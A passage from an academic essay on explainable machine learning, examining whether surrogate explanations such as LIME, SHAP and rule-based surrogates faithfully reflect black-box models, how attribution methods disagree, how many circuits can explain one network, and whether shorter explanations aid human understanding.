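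Later work found similar problems in other methods. Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that in 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues obtained explanations from LIME and from SHAP, another feature-attribution method, that hid the feature that most influenced the output. In 2021 they showed that someone can also manipulate counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have reversed a decision. (Sullivan describes the bail experiment as a manipulation of LIME too, but Lakkaraju and Bastani used their version of MUSE.) These later results concern what the methods produce, so they don't show whether the trust rates would hold up with more participants.

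### Using a readable model from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding surrogates altogether when a decision can seriously harm someone. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says black boxes should not be used for high-stakes decisions unless they are absolutely necessary, and expresses doubt that they ever are.

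Rudin's first argument is that explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate captured everything the black box computes, its owner could use the surrogate and discard the black box. So a surrogate worth keeping beside the original must sometimes be wrong, and a user can't tell when. This is a good argument for the bank, but an auditor can't replace the bank's model and could still use a surrogate that matched it exactly.

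Rudin's second argument is that even a surrogate with almost perfect fidelity may use different features from the black box. The example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In the bail experiment an acceptable explanation hid an objectionable model, whereas here the explanation may have led people to condemn a model for something it doesn't do. Always choosing the more alarming rule would therefore be no safer than always choosing the more comfortable one.

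Rudin calls the usual objection, that readable models predict less well, a myth for data with meaningful features such as age or income. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than switching algorithms did. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries for each person. If 1% of those entries contain a typing error, roughly 73% of forms will have at least one error.

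Páez defends surrogates in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, but describes a similar result. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 cases to build a checklist for deciding whom to release before trial. The checklist used only the defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, and it did as well as random forests (large collections of decision trees) trained on 64 features.

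The case is weaker for images, games and translation, where many developers see a clear advantage for neural networks, as Fleisher (2022) points out in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. Rudin thinks that even image models can be partly readable without losing accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg add that claims that a model is readable by design also need testing. Researchers used to treat attention, the weights a language model gives to different words, as an explanation that came with the model, until later studies cast doubt on this.

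Under Rudin's policy, many readable models may still fit the data equally well, but choosing among them doesn't affect faithfulness. If the bank adopts A as its lending rule, income is the reason for each decision. The bank's preference for a respectable feature then changes who gets a loan, and high earners from S get one. With a surrogate, the same preference changes only what applicants hear about the decision.

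But the policy comes too late for people already refused because of a black-box model. Rudin also admits that companies profit from keeping their models secret, and sees regulation as the only way around this.

### Showing several explanations

Another way to avoid choosing is to show users conflicting explanations. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) tested this by having people spot deceptive reviews, a task where a correct answer exists but people can't check it directly. When participants saw an argument against the model's prediction, they were less likely to rely on the model when they shouldn't. The study used only this task, with examples that were difficult for the model, and the paper claims no general effect.

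Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with the six law students who had not taken part in the main study. These students could explore several explanations of the biased model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. That is close to the 9.1% of students who trusted it after seeing the model itself, though six people are too few to establish a rate.

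Sullivan suggests combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, just as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond for different purposes. A combination is harder to manipulate. Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME didn't work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. Sullivan notes that someone needs a rule for weighing explanations that disagree, and that several explanations at once can confuse people, so the approach may suit engineers who audit models more than it suits the public.

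A set of explanations can also mislead by omission. If the bank shows customers rule A and list C, they see two conflicting accounts and may think the bank is being open, but neither includes the district. An auditor could prevent this by reporting what all the adequate surrogates have in common. A uses income, B uses district and C uses neither, so the auditor would report that the log doesn't show that any feature is necessary. That would be accurate, but a refused applicant couldn't act on it.

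*Dissenting Explanations* looks for conflict by finding models that make different predictions for the same case, so its method would contrast A with B only for someone like the high earner from S, not for anyone in the log.

### The reply that useful science also distorts

Fleisher defends surrogates against what he calls the rationalization objection. According to this objection, a surrogate probably can't give people a significant degree of understanding, because it computes something different from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interact, and a well-known model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Scientists know that these assumptions are false, but the models still help people understand gases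 and bats.

Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealizations. Fleisher lists three signs that a distortion is an idealization and not merely a mistake:

- it makes the model simple enough to follow;
- it flags factors that make no difference, by setting them to zero;
- it suppresses some real influences so that others stand out.

LIME's explanations show all three, since they are short, give most features no weight and consider only small changes to one case.

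Rule A also appears to show the three signs, since it is short, gives the district no weight and draws attention to income. But the gas law can leave out interactions because they hardly affect the pressure in the right conditions, whereas the district decides every loan. A person has to know what the model uses before they can tell whether A leaves out an irrelevant factor or the relevant one. Fleisher says that the three signs are fallible evidence, and that surrogates must also meet the standards for any scientific model, such as empirical adequacy and successful prediction.

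He concedes that current methods often disagree about which features matter and fail under deliberate attack, so successful uses may be rare. He also holds that when a bank owes someone a justification, the reason it gives must be the one that drove the decision. By that standard, giving rule A to a refused applicant is a failure, even if A is an acceptable idealization for some other purpose.

Páez concludes that a small surrogate is a tool, and that its value lies in what a particular user can do with it. He doesn't think surrogates are idealizations of the usual kinds. Scientists adopt some idealizations because the full calculation is too hard, and expect to put the detail back later, but putting all the detail back into a surrogate would only recreate the black box. Other idealizations keep just the true causes that make a difference. Many surrogates with different features may be equally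 accurate, though, and Páez sees no known truth that would single one out.

This concedes a large part of the critics' case, because it gives up the claim that the surrogate identifies what the black box relies on. Páez still wants users to be able to say correctly what the model would do if things were different, and rule A fails that test for an applicant from S who plans to earn more. But his two conditions for a good small surrogate are that it approximates the model reasonably well and that user studies confirm people can interpret it, and A would probably meet both. Researchers also often skip the user studies. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included one.

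Sullivan accepts that distortion can be useful and asks how to tell when it misleads. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, though it tracked nitrogen from farms much further. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and its makers later removed the five-kilometre limit.

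Her test follows an explanation from its purpose to the person who receives it. The designer states what the explanation is for, justifies the kind of simplification it uses, turns the aims of that simplification into a rule that an experiment can check, and finds out whether users understand the limits. For simplifications that should keep only what makes a difference, she considers two strict rules. The first is agreement with the black box on every possible input. The second, which she calls elimination, requires

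$$t(X\setminus Y)=t(X)\quad\text{for every }Y\subseteq I_s$$

where $t$ is the black box, $X$ is the set of a case's features and $I_s$ contains the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. In words, anyone can take away what the explanation calls irrelevant and the black box will still give the same output. A weaker version of either rule requires it to hold only with some minimum probability.

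Elimination rules out A and C because they leave out the district, and changing it from N to S turns an approval into a refusal. B leaves out income but passes, because changing the income doesn't alter the decision. The longer rule also passes, since a surrogate can't fail elimination for including a feature that the model doesn't need. Simplification in Sullivan's sense also involves using as few features as possible, which would favour B. Choosing by compactness is reasonable at this stage because elimination has already excluded the surrogates that left out something important.

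Sullivan concedes that the leading methods mostly fail. She cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination, though Jacovi and Goldberg describe one that comes close, in which researchers erase the parts of an input that an explanation ranks lowest and check whether the decision stays the same.

Her last step, checking what users take away, would also have caught a problem in the bail experiment. The students had read that the explanations were only correlational, and most of those who saw rule sets 1 and 3 trusted the model anyway. So warning people about an explanation's limits isn't enough to show that they have understood them.

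### Whether a demand for adequacy would have blocked the misleading rules

Müller and colleagues consider usefulness only when choosing among surrogates that match every recorded output. None of the three rule sets meets that standard. The test set held about 8,000 defendants, so rule set 3, with a fidelity of 98.2%, disagreed with the model on roughly 140 of them. If those cases had been in the observation base, the designers would have had to repair the rule set before anyone could use it. All three rule sets would have met a looser requirement of 95% fidelity.

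However, the demand doesn't favour the more honest explanation. Rule set 2, which shows race and gender, would also have failed, with about 90 contradictions. The designers could repair rule set 3 without bringing back race and gender, by adding conditions on the other 35 features until the rules matched the whole record. This would work unless the model treated two defendants differently even though they had the same values for all 35 features, and such pairs may be rare with so many features.

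The repaired rule set would be longer, perhaps by dozens of rules that each cover a single defendant. A reader who looked for internal coherence might be suspicious of it. But a user who cared only whether race and gender appeared would have as much reason as before to trust the biased model, and could now add that the explanation matched every case on file. The designers would have to document that they had excluded race and gender, which might alert an outside auditor.

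Resubmitting a defendant's record with only the race changed could show that the rule set is misleading. If the model's decision changes and the result is added to the observation base, no surrogate that omits race can match both records. The adequacy requirement would then exclude the rules, but under the framework the maintainers decide whether to run the test.

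## Whether extra observations of the model can settle the choice

An auditor who resubmits a defendant's record with only the race changed gets one more input-output pair. The auditor may also be able to measure something else about how the model handles a case, such as how much each feature contributed to the output. An auxiliary observable is a measurement of this kind that the surrogate must also be consistent with. Müller and colleagues allow such measurements in their 2026 framework because fewer surrogates should fit both the outputs and the added measurements. Whether this settles the choice depends on which surrogates a measurement rules out, and on whether a different measurement would have ruled out others.

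### How an extra measurement narrows the field

Without auxiliary observables, each record consists of an input $x_i$ and the black box's output $t(x_i)$. A feature attribution adds a third item, the set $I_i$ of features with the highest scores for that case. A surrogate $s$ then fits the record only if

$$s(x_i)=t(x_i)\quad\text{and}\quad F(s,x_i)=I_i$$

where $F(s,x_i)$ is the set of features in the rule that $s$ applies to the case.

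Suppose again that the bank stored attributions giving all the weight to the district. These attributions rule out rule A. The table shows how the other surrogates do under two standards for matching features.

| Surrogate | Matches the outputs | Features it uses | Uses exactly the district | Uses at least the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Yes | Income | No | No |
| Rule B | Yes | District | Yes | Yes |
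| List C | Yes | Debt, age, job length | No | No |
| The longer rule | Yes | Income, district | No | Yes |

Either standard eliminates C as well as A. The longer rule is eliminated only if the features must match exactly. CoBoT, the rule-building algorithm of Müller and colleagues, requires an exact match.

The exact standard therefore distinguishes between two rules that agree on every possible input, which no query could do, but it may favor the wrong one. If the bank's program ran the longer rule, its outputs would still depend only on the district, so an attribution method that works from outputs would still give income no weight. The exact standard would then reject the rule the program used.

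Attributions can also fail to distinguish between surrogates that use the right features. Suppose income is the only feature attributed for three approved applicants, who earn 50, 55 and 60. One surrogate might approve incomes from 50 to 60, while another might have one rule for incomes from 50 to 55 and a second for exactly 60. Both match the outputs and the attributions, but only the first covers an applicant who earns 57.

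### How LIME and integrated gradients compute scores

LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of one case and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

Take an approved applicant from N with an income of 55, and suppose LIME makes only four copies.

| Income | District | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | N | 1 (approve) |
| 30 | N | 1 (approve) |
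| 55 | S | 0 (refuse) |
| 30 | S | 0 (refuse) |

A linear model with a coefficient of 0 for income and 1 for district fits all four copies, so the attribution gives all the weight to district. The second and third copies make this possible because they have combinations of income and district that nobody in the log has. If income and district always changed together, any division of the weight between them would fit equally well, and A and B would be tied again.

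LIME's score summarizes further queries to the model. In their 2026 demonstration, Müller and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of each abalone and reduced the results to seven scores. An auditor could instead keep the copies and the model's outputs for them as ordinary observations. A single copy with an income of 55 and an address in S would then refute A, without any score to interpret. But 5,000 copies of each of 4,177 abalone would make about 21 million observations, and many of the copies might describe animals that could not exist.

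Integrated gradients works differently. A gradient measures how fast the model's score for an output rises or falls as one feature changes slightly. The method starts from a reference case $x'$, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual case $x$. Each feature's score is its total change along the way, multiplied by the average gradient:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

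Here $f$ is the model's numerical score and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered. The scores for all the features add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$.

The baseline can determine which features seem to matter. Suppose another lender's model multiplies an applicant's income, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a district code that is 1 for N and 0 for S. An applicant from N with an income of 1 gets the highest score, 1.

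| Baseline | Score for income | Score for district |
|---|---|---|
| Income 0, district S | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income 0, district N | 1 | 0 |
| Income 1, district S | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the district scores zero because the applicant and the baseline are both in N, although moving the applicant to S would cut the model's score from 1 to 0. LIME would give both features positive scores, since lowering either one lowers the model's score. Both results are correct, because LIME describes how small changes to this applicant would affect the model's score, while integrated gradients divides up the difference in the model's score between this applicant and the baseline.

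Gradients and activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and its output) are a different kind of measurement from a query, because getting them normally requires access to the model's internals. Two models that give the same score for every possible input also have the same gradients, so integrated gradients cannot tell them apart, although their activations may be quite different.

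### What changed when CoBoT used a different method

Müller and colleagues (2025) ran CoBoT with both attribution methods on three neural networks. One sorted abalone into three classes, another sorted dry beans into seven, and the third classified breast-cancer cases from the Breast-w dataset. They limited the number of features per rule, $k$, to two, four or six. The table gives the number of subspaces (distinct sets of important features), the number of boxes (rules) and the accuracy (the share of held-out cases on which the surrogate matched the network).

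| Dataset | $k$ | Integrated gradients: subspaces / boxes / accuracy | LIME: subspaces / boxes / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 2 | 18 / 72 / 87% | 6 / 74 / 91% |
| Abalone | 4 | 62 / 99 / 84% | 12 / 13 / 98% |
| Abalone | 6 | 86 / 136 / 83% | 16 / 17 / 96% |
| Dry Bean | 2 | 74 / 130 / 94% | 52 / 71 / 97% |
| Dry Bean | 4 | 337 / 359 / 81% | 177 / 194 / 87% |
| Dry Bean | 6 | 567 / 588 / 74% | 291 / 304 / 81% |

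The surrogate they describe in most detail, for abalone with integrated gradients and $k=2$, has 72 boxes and an accuracy of 87%. With LIME and $k=4$, the same network gets a surrogate with 13 boxes and an accuracy of 98%. This comparison changes both the attribution method and $k$. When $k=2$ for both methods, the accuracies differ by only four points and the surrogates have almost equal numbers of boxes. When $k=4$ for both, the accuracies differ by 14 points, and the integrated-gradients surrogate has more than seven times as many boxes.

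On Dry Bean, LIME's lead is smaller, between three and seven points, and both methods do worse as $k$ rises. A higher $k$ allows many more combinations of features, so each subspace has fewer cases to build rules from. With integrated gradients and $k=6$, nearly half of the 588 boxes contain a single bean. More detailed measurement can therefore lead a surrogate to memorise the recorded cases.

On Breast-w the ranking reverses. LIME gave no feature a positive score in 56% of the 10,000 cases, so CoBoT had nothing to build a rule from in those cases. The LIME surrogates matched the network on only 46 to 47% of held-out cases, compared with 98% for integrated gradients at $k=2$. Müller and colleagues say they are free to switch to integrated gradients in such cases.

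These accuracies don't show which method identifies the features that a network uses, because each surrogate is scored with its own attribution method. For every held-out case, the method selects a subspace, and the surrogate is right if a box in that subspace contains the case and has the same output as the network. A method could name debt for every approved applicant and age for every refused one, regardless of how the model works. CoBoT would then need only one box for each feature, and its accuracy would be close to 100%. Something similar may have helped LIME on abalone, as in the 2026 demonstration, because at least 11 of its 12 subspaces at $k=4$ have only one box. A fairer test would also score each surrogate with the other method's attributions.

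### When attribution methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee had seen two explanations of a loan refusal that conflicted over whether a bankruptcy had made the refusal more or less likely.

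Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on models for four datasets. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, they compared the five features, out of seven, that each method ranked highest. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so agreement can't fall below 60%, and a fairly high value is weak evidence that the methods agree. Comparing the order of all seven features is more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two orders were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

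The disagreement was worse on a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists. But on images divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, shared 95% of their top features. For methods that use sampling, Krishna and colleagues took enough samples that adding more hardly changed the scores, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

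They also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In about a third of cases, participants said they generally preferred one method, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer. In another 32%, they said one explanation matched their intuition better. An auditor who chooses the attribution that looks more sensible, and then rejects every surrogate that conflicts with it, is still using prior beliefs to choose the surrogate.

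*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests letting developers adjust the model itself to control how much explanation methods disagree about it. This doesn't help an auditor who can't change the model. And if developers have trained a model to make the methods agree, that agreement may be weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) examined how disagreement affects rules built from attributions. CFIRE is an earlier algorithm by some of the researchers behind CoBoT. It finds sets of features that an attribution method often marks as important together, draws boxes in the subspaces those features define, and selects a small number of boxes that cover the cases. Müller's team trained 50 networks on each of 14 datasets and built rules for all 700 networks, using LIME, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP.

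One network predicted whether people would donate blood. Its inputs included the amount they had given, the time since their last donation and the time since their first. The two methods led to these rules:

| Method | Rule for "will not donate" | Rule for "will donate" |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Amount from 250 to 4,250 | Last donation 1 to 4 months ago, and amount from 1,250 to 8,500 |
| Integrated gradients | Last donation up to 23 months ago, and first donation 2 to 98 months ago | Amount from 4,625 to 8,500 |

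Both sets of rules have an F1 score of about 90%, a measure that combines precision with coverage. But the time since the last donation helps the first set identify donors and the second identify non-donors. Fit and number of rules give almost no basis for choosing between them.

No attribution method was best overall. For four of the 700 networks, no method led to usable rules. Of the other 696, only 120 had a single method that led to the best rules on all four measures (F1, precision, coverage and size). KernelSHAP was that method for 52% of the 120, integrated gradients for 27% and LIME for 21%.

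CFIRE also provides evidence that matching a model's attributions is a further constraint on rules, beyond matching its outputs. On a breast-cancer dataset with the same name as the one in the CoBoT study, the LIME-based rules had an average F1 score of 95%. But when a rule applied to a case, LIME had marked only about 35% of the rule's features as important for that case. Most of those rules would presumably fail if their features also had to match.

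This result also casts doubt on the explanation that LIME doesn't work on Breast-w. CFIRE treats a feature as important if its score is far enough from zero in either direction, whereas CoBoT requires a positive score. CoBoT's difficulty may therefore come as much from how it uses the scores as from LIME.

Even after choosing one attribution method, a designer may have to use compactness to decide between explanations that fit equally well. In *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) removed every CFIRE rule that never decided an output on the cases used to build the surrogate. The surrogate's outputs on those cases stayed the same, but it became 16% shorter on average with KernelSHAP, 8% with LIME and 5% with integrated gradients. The long and short versions come from the same outputs and attributions. When they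 allowed the surrogate's accuracy on those cases to fall by up to 5%, its size fell by 31 to 45%, with almost no change in F1 on new cases.

### Whether the choice of measurement is only pragmatic

Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody has a principled way to decide which attribution method is correct, so the best one is the most practical, for instance because it needs less computation. In 2026 they wrote that auxiliary observables let people test a surrogate in finer detail and increase users' confidence, but don't reveal the model's real reasoning.

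This reasonably describes why someone adds a measurement. A city may install air-quality sensors for purely practical reasons, but once the readings are in the record, a theory of the city's air that contradicts them is inadequate, however useful it may be. Attributions have the same effect in the loan example. Rule A fits the record when the record contains only inputs and outputs, and stops fitting when the bank adds attributions, although no decision has changed. So a measurement chosen for its usefulness determines which surrogates are adequate, even though usefulness was supposed to count only after adequacy.

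Van Fraassen's own standard avoids this problem because it counts a theory as inadequate if the theory is wrong about a phenomenon, even one that nobody has recorded. Under the 2026 framework, however, whoever decides what to record also influences what counts as adequate.

An attribution is also probably not an observation in the same sense as an output. Anyone can observe how the model responds to LIME's altered copies. The claim that the model relied on the district is an interpretation of those responses, and a constructive empiricist can decline to believe it. A test closer to what people can observe would run LIME on both the model and the surrogate, with the same altered copies, and compare the scores. Rule A would fail because its score for income would be high and the model's would be zero. B and the longer rule would both pass, since they respond identically to every copy.

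CoBoT doesn't make this comparison, because it uses LIME's output without first predicting which features LIME will mark as important for a new case. If LIME marks an unexpected combination, CoBoT starts a new group of boxes. The attributions therefore control which features go into a rule, but they can't show that the surrogate was wrong about which features matter.

A bank that is free to choose the measurement can also use that choice to protect an explanation it likes. The lender whose model multiplies income by district, for example, could choose a baseline with no income and an address in N. Integrated gradients would then give the district a score of zero for every applicant from N, and approval rules that mention only income would match the stored attributions. The bank would have to state the baseline in the documentation that Müller and colleagues require, but a reader would need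 some expertise to see that this baseline hides the district's effect.

Recording the results of several methods would make this harder, but it could leave no surrogate that meets the exact standard. If LIME lists income and district for an applicant and integrated gradients lists only income, no rule can match both lists exactly. The auditor would then have to give one method priority or accept a looser standard. It would be safer to choose the methods, the baseline and the standard before checking which surrogates pass.

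### Whether full access to the internals ends multiplicity

Someone with the source code of the bank's model could see whether it checks income, and so distinguish B from the longer rule. A neural network's weights aren't labeled, so anyone examining them has to work out what each part does. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria for doing this leave only one explanation.

One of their networks had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It had learned XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two directions:

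- They deleted parts of the network and kept every remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.
- They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for units whose activations followed the algorithm's intermediate steps. To check a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, and compared the resulting outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of mapping them onto the network.

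Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

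These counts overstate the problem for someone who wants to know which features matter. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in the model as two incompatible explanations. XOR can't be computed from one input, so both inputs matter in every explanation. A regulator who asks whether a lending model uses the district would not get 45,500 different answers.

A circuit that works on its own may not be the part that the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that addresses this. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough. In their experiments, doing so did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.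 They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each allows people to predict and control the network.

Méloux and colleagues left open whether the problem persists in large models, and three papers from 2026 each answer part of that question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it persists in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the different circuits performed the same function, so much of the multiplicity was in where the computation took place, not in what was computed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the conclusion of Méloux and colleagues and measures the consequences when a company files an explanation as evidence. It found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable, and that circuit-level evidence was not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis.

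These two results may not conflict, because the first paper varied the inputs and the second varied the analyst's choices. If that explains the difference, fixing the method of analysis in advance would leave fewer competing explanations, although it wouldn't show that the method was the right one.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families as they answered questions. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. So the number of rival explanations may vary from one output to the next, and an auditor may find more of them for a borderline loan decision than for a clear approval.

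### Tests on models with a known mechanism

The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to test these methods on models whose mechanism researchers already know. Krishna and colleagues note that the true importance of each feature is usually unavailable in real applications, which is why the accuracies in the CoBoT study are hard to interpret. But researchers can write separate programs that follow rule A, rule B, list C and the longer rule, then give auditors the outputs alone, the outputs with attributions, or the outputs with the internals.

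Researchers would need to count how many surrogates still fit after the auditor adds the extra measurement, and check whether the faithful surrogate is among them. A method that reduces a hundred candidates to one has made matters worse if it removed the faithful one. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with several attribution methods and baselines. The extra observations have settled the choice if the faithful surrogate is the one that survives each time. If the survivor changes with the method, the auditor has to choose among measurements instead of among surrogates.

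Such a test would add no information about B and the longer rule, which neither LIME nor integrated gradients can distinguish. Experiments would be more useful for models whose features are correlated or interact, as income and district do in the second lender's model. For small networks, the compact proofs described earlier are another option, since they check an explanation directly against the weights.

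Success on small, artificial models might not carry over to larger ones. Krishna and colleagues found that attribution methods disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on a simpler logistic regression trained on the same data, and they suggest disagreement may grow with complexity. Researchers could run a more realistic test by planting a known rule in a model trained on real data, as Liu and Yang did with flaws in their stroke models. They could then check whether an attribution method leads to a surrogate that contains the planted rule, although the rest of the model's mechanism would remain unknown.

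## Whether shorter explanations help people understand a model

Several surrogates can remain after extra measurements, and a designer may then pick the shortest because readers should find it easier to follow. Experiments can test whether they do. To inform this choice, an experiment has to compare explanations of different lengths that have equal fidelity to the same model. If fidelity also differs, readers' scores will partly reflect that difference.

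Few experiments fully meet this condition, and their measures differ. Some measure how quickly people answer, while others measure how many answers are correct, what ratings people give, or whether they notice when the model is wrong. An explanation's length can affect one of these measures without affecting the others.

### Early comparisons of form

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, observed that most research on predictive models tried to make them more accurate. They used a credit-scoring task to compare how well people understood decision tables, trees and rules. According to Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, people preferred decision tables to the other formats and answered more accurately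 with them.

A full decision table has an entry for every combination of conditions, so it can be larger than a tree that makes the same decisions. With three yes-or-no conditions, the table has eight entries, while a tree may need only four leaves. People may therefore do better with the format that has more entries, which is a reason not to compare sizes across formats. The finding is about layout, so it applies to a tie between explanations only when the formats contain the same decisions.

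A 2016 user study accompanied the method for building interpretable decision sets, which penalizes long and overlapping rules. Forty-seven students on a data-mining course at Stanford each answered twelve questions about rules for diagnosing six diseases. Some saw an unordered set of rules and others saw an ordered list, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. The students who saw the set described the boundaries between diagnoses faster and more accurately.

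The number of rules can't explain this, since the set had 12 and the list 11. But someone who applies a rule from the list must first check that none of the earlier rules applies. When the researchers counted those earlier conditions, the average rule had 8.5 conditions in the list and 3.2 in the set. So the study favors shorter explanations only if "shorter" means fewer conditions for the reader to work through. The set also fit slightly better, scoring 61 for predicting the patients' diseases to the list's 59, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The list had no rule for two of the six diseases.

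### The cost of an extra line or concept

Narayanan and colleagues varied length directly by writing the explanations themselves. Online participants read rules that supposedly described what an alien likes to eat in various situations, or which drugs suit its symptoms. They then judged whether a recommendation for a given situation agreed with the rules. Nobody has firm beliefs about an alien's diet, so this design separates the effect of length from the effect of coherence with prior beliefs. Of the 600 people recruited, 452 met the criteria for inclusion, mainly by answering practice questions correctly. Each took part in one of six experiments, three about food and three about medicine.

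The experiments changed three things:

- the size of the explanation, from two to ten lines, with two or five terms in each line's output;
- the number of new concepts, for example a line that defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing";
- the number of times the same condition appears.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used nearly the same design but also asked participants to predict a recommendation themselves and to say whether a change in the situation would alter the alien's satisfaction. This time 367 of 900 recruits met the criteria. The table shows how many seconds each change to the explanation added to a correct answer, with the food setting first and the medical setting second.

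| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in the outputs | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Defining concepts on their own lines instead of spelling them out | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
| One more appearance of the same condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

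A new concept added more time than a new line in both studies. An extra line added about three times as much time in 2018 as in 2019, so the exact figures seem to depend on details of the design. In 2019 the effect of extra lines was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which), and the effect of repetition was not significant in either.

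Both teams expected people to be faster when a concept had a name and a line of its own, but the fourth row shows that people were faster when the rules spelled the concept out each time. Suppose that ten rules in a list all contain the conditions "debt below 10 and age at least 30". Naming these conditions once and using the name in the rules would shorten the description, but these results suggest that it would slow readers down. Lage and colleagues think separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might help.

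The evidence on accuracy is less consistent. Narayanan and colleagues say length had little effect, but their coefficients imply that lengthening explanations from two lines to ten reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the food setting and about 14 in the medical one. Only the medical result is clearly significant after correction for the number of tests. The paper describes these coefficients as logistic, but their p-values are too small for a logistic regression on so few answers, so they appear to be changes in the share of correct answers. In the 2019 study, no change to the explanations significantly affected accuracy.

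Both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and neither set a time limit. Participants could therefore take longer over a harder explanation instead of getting the answer wrong. A clerk with a hundred applications to check by noon couldn't take that extra time. Participants were mostly more satisfied when they answered faster, perhaps because finishing quickly meant they earned more per hour.

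In the 2019 experiments on explanation size, the task affected response time more than the explanation's length did. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer a question about a changed situation than to make a simple prediction, but only 8 to 9 seconds longer when the explanation grew from two lines to ten. They also made more mistakes on the questions about changed situations.

All these explanations fitted perfectly, because the rules defined what the alien wanted. But a ten-line explanation described a more complicated alien than a two-line one, and no alien had both a long and a short explanation. The experiments therefore show that simple systems are quicker to explain than complicated ones. They give only indirect support for choosing the shorter of two explanations of the same system, because that step assumes that a line takes the same time to read whatever it describes.

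### Models with two and eight features

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied something closer to the auditor's choice. In four preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. One version used two features, adding \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot to a constant. The other kept these amounts and added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients (the "clear" versions) and others saw only the predictions (the "black-box" versions). Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

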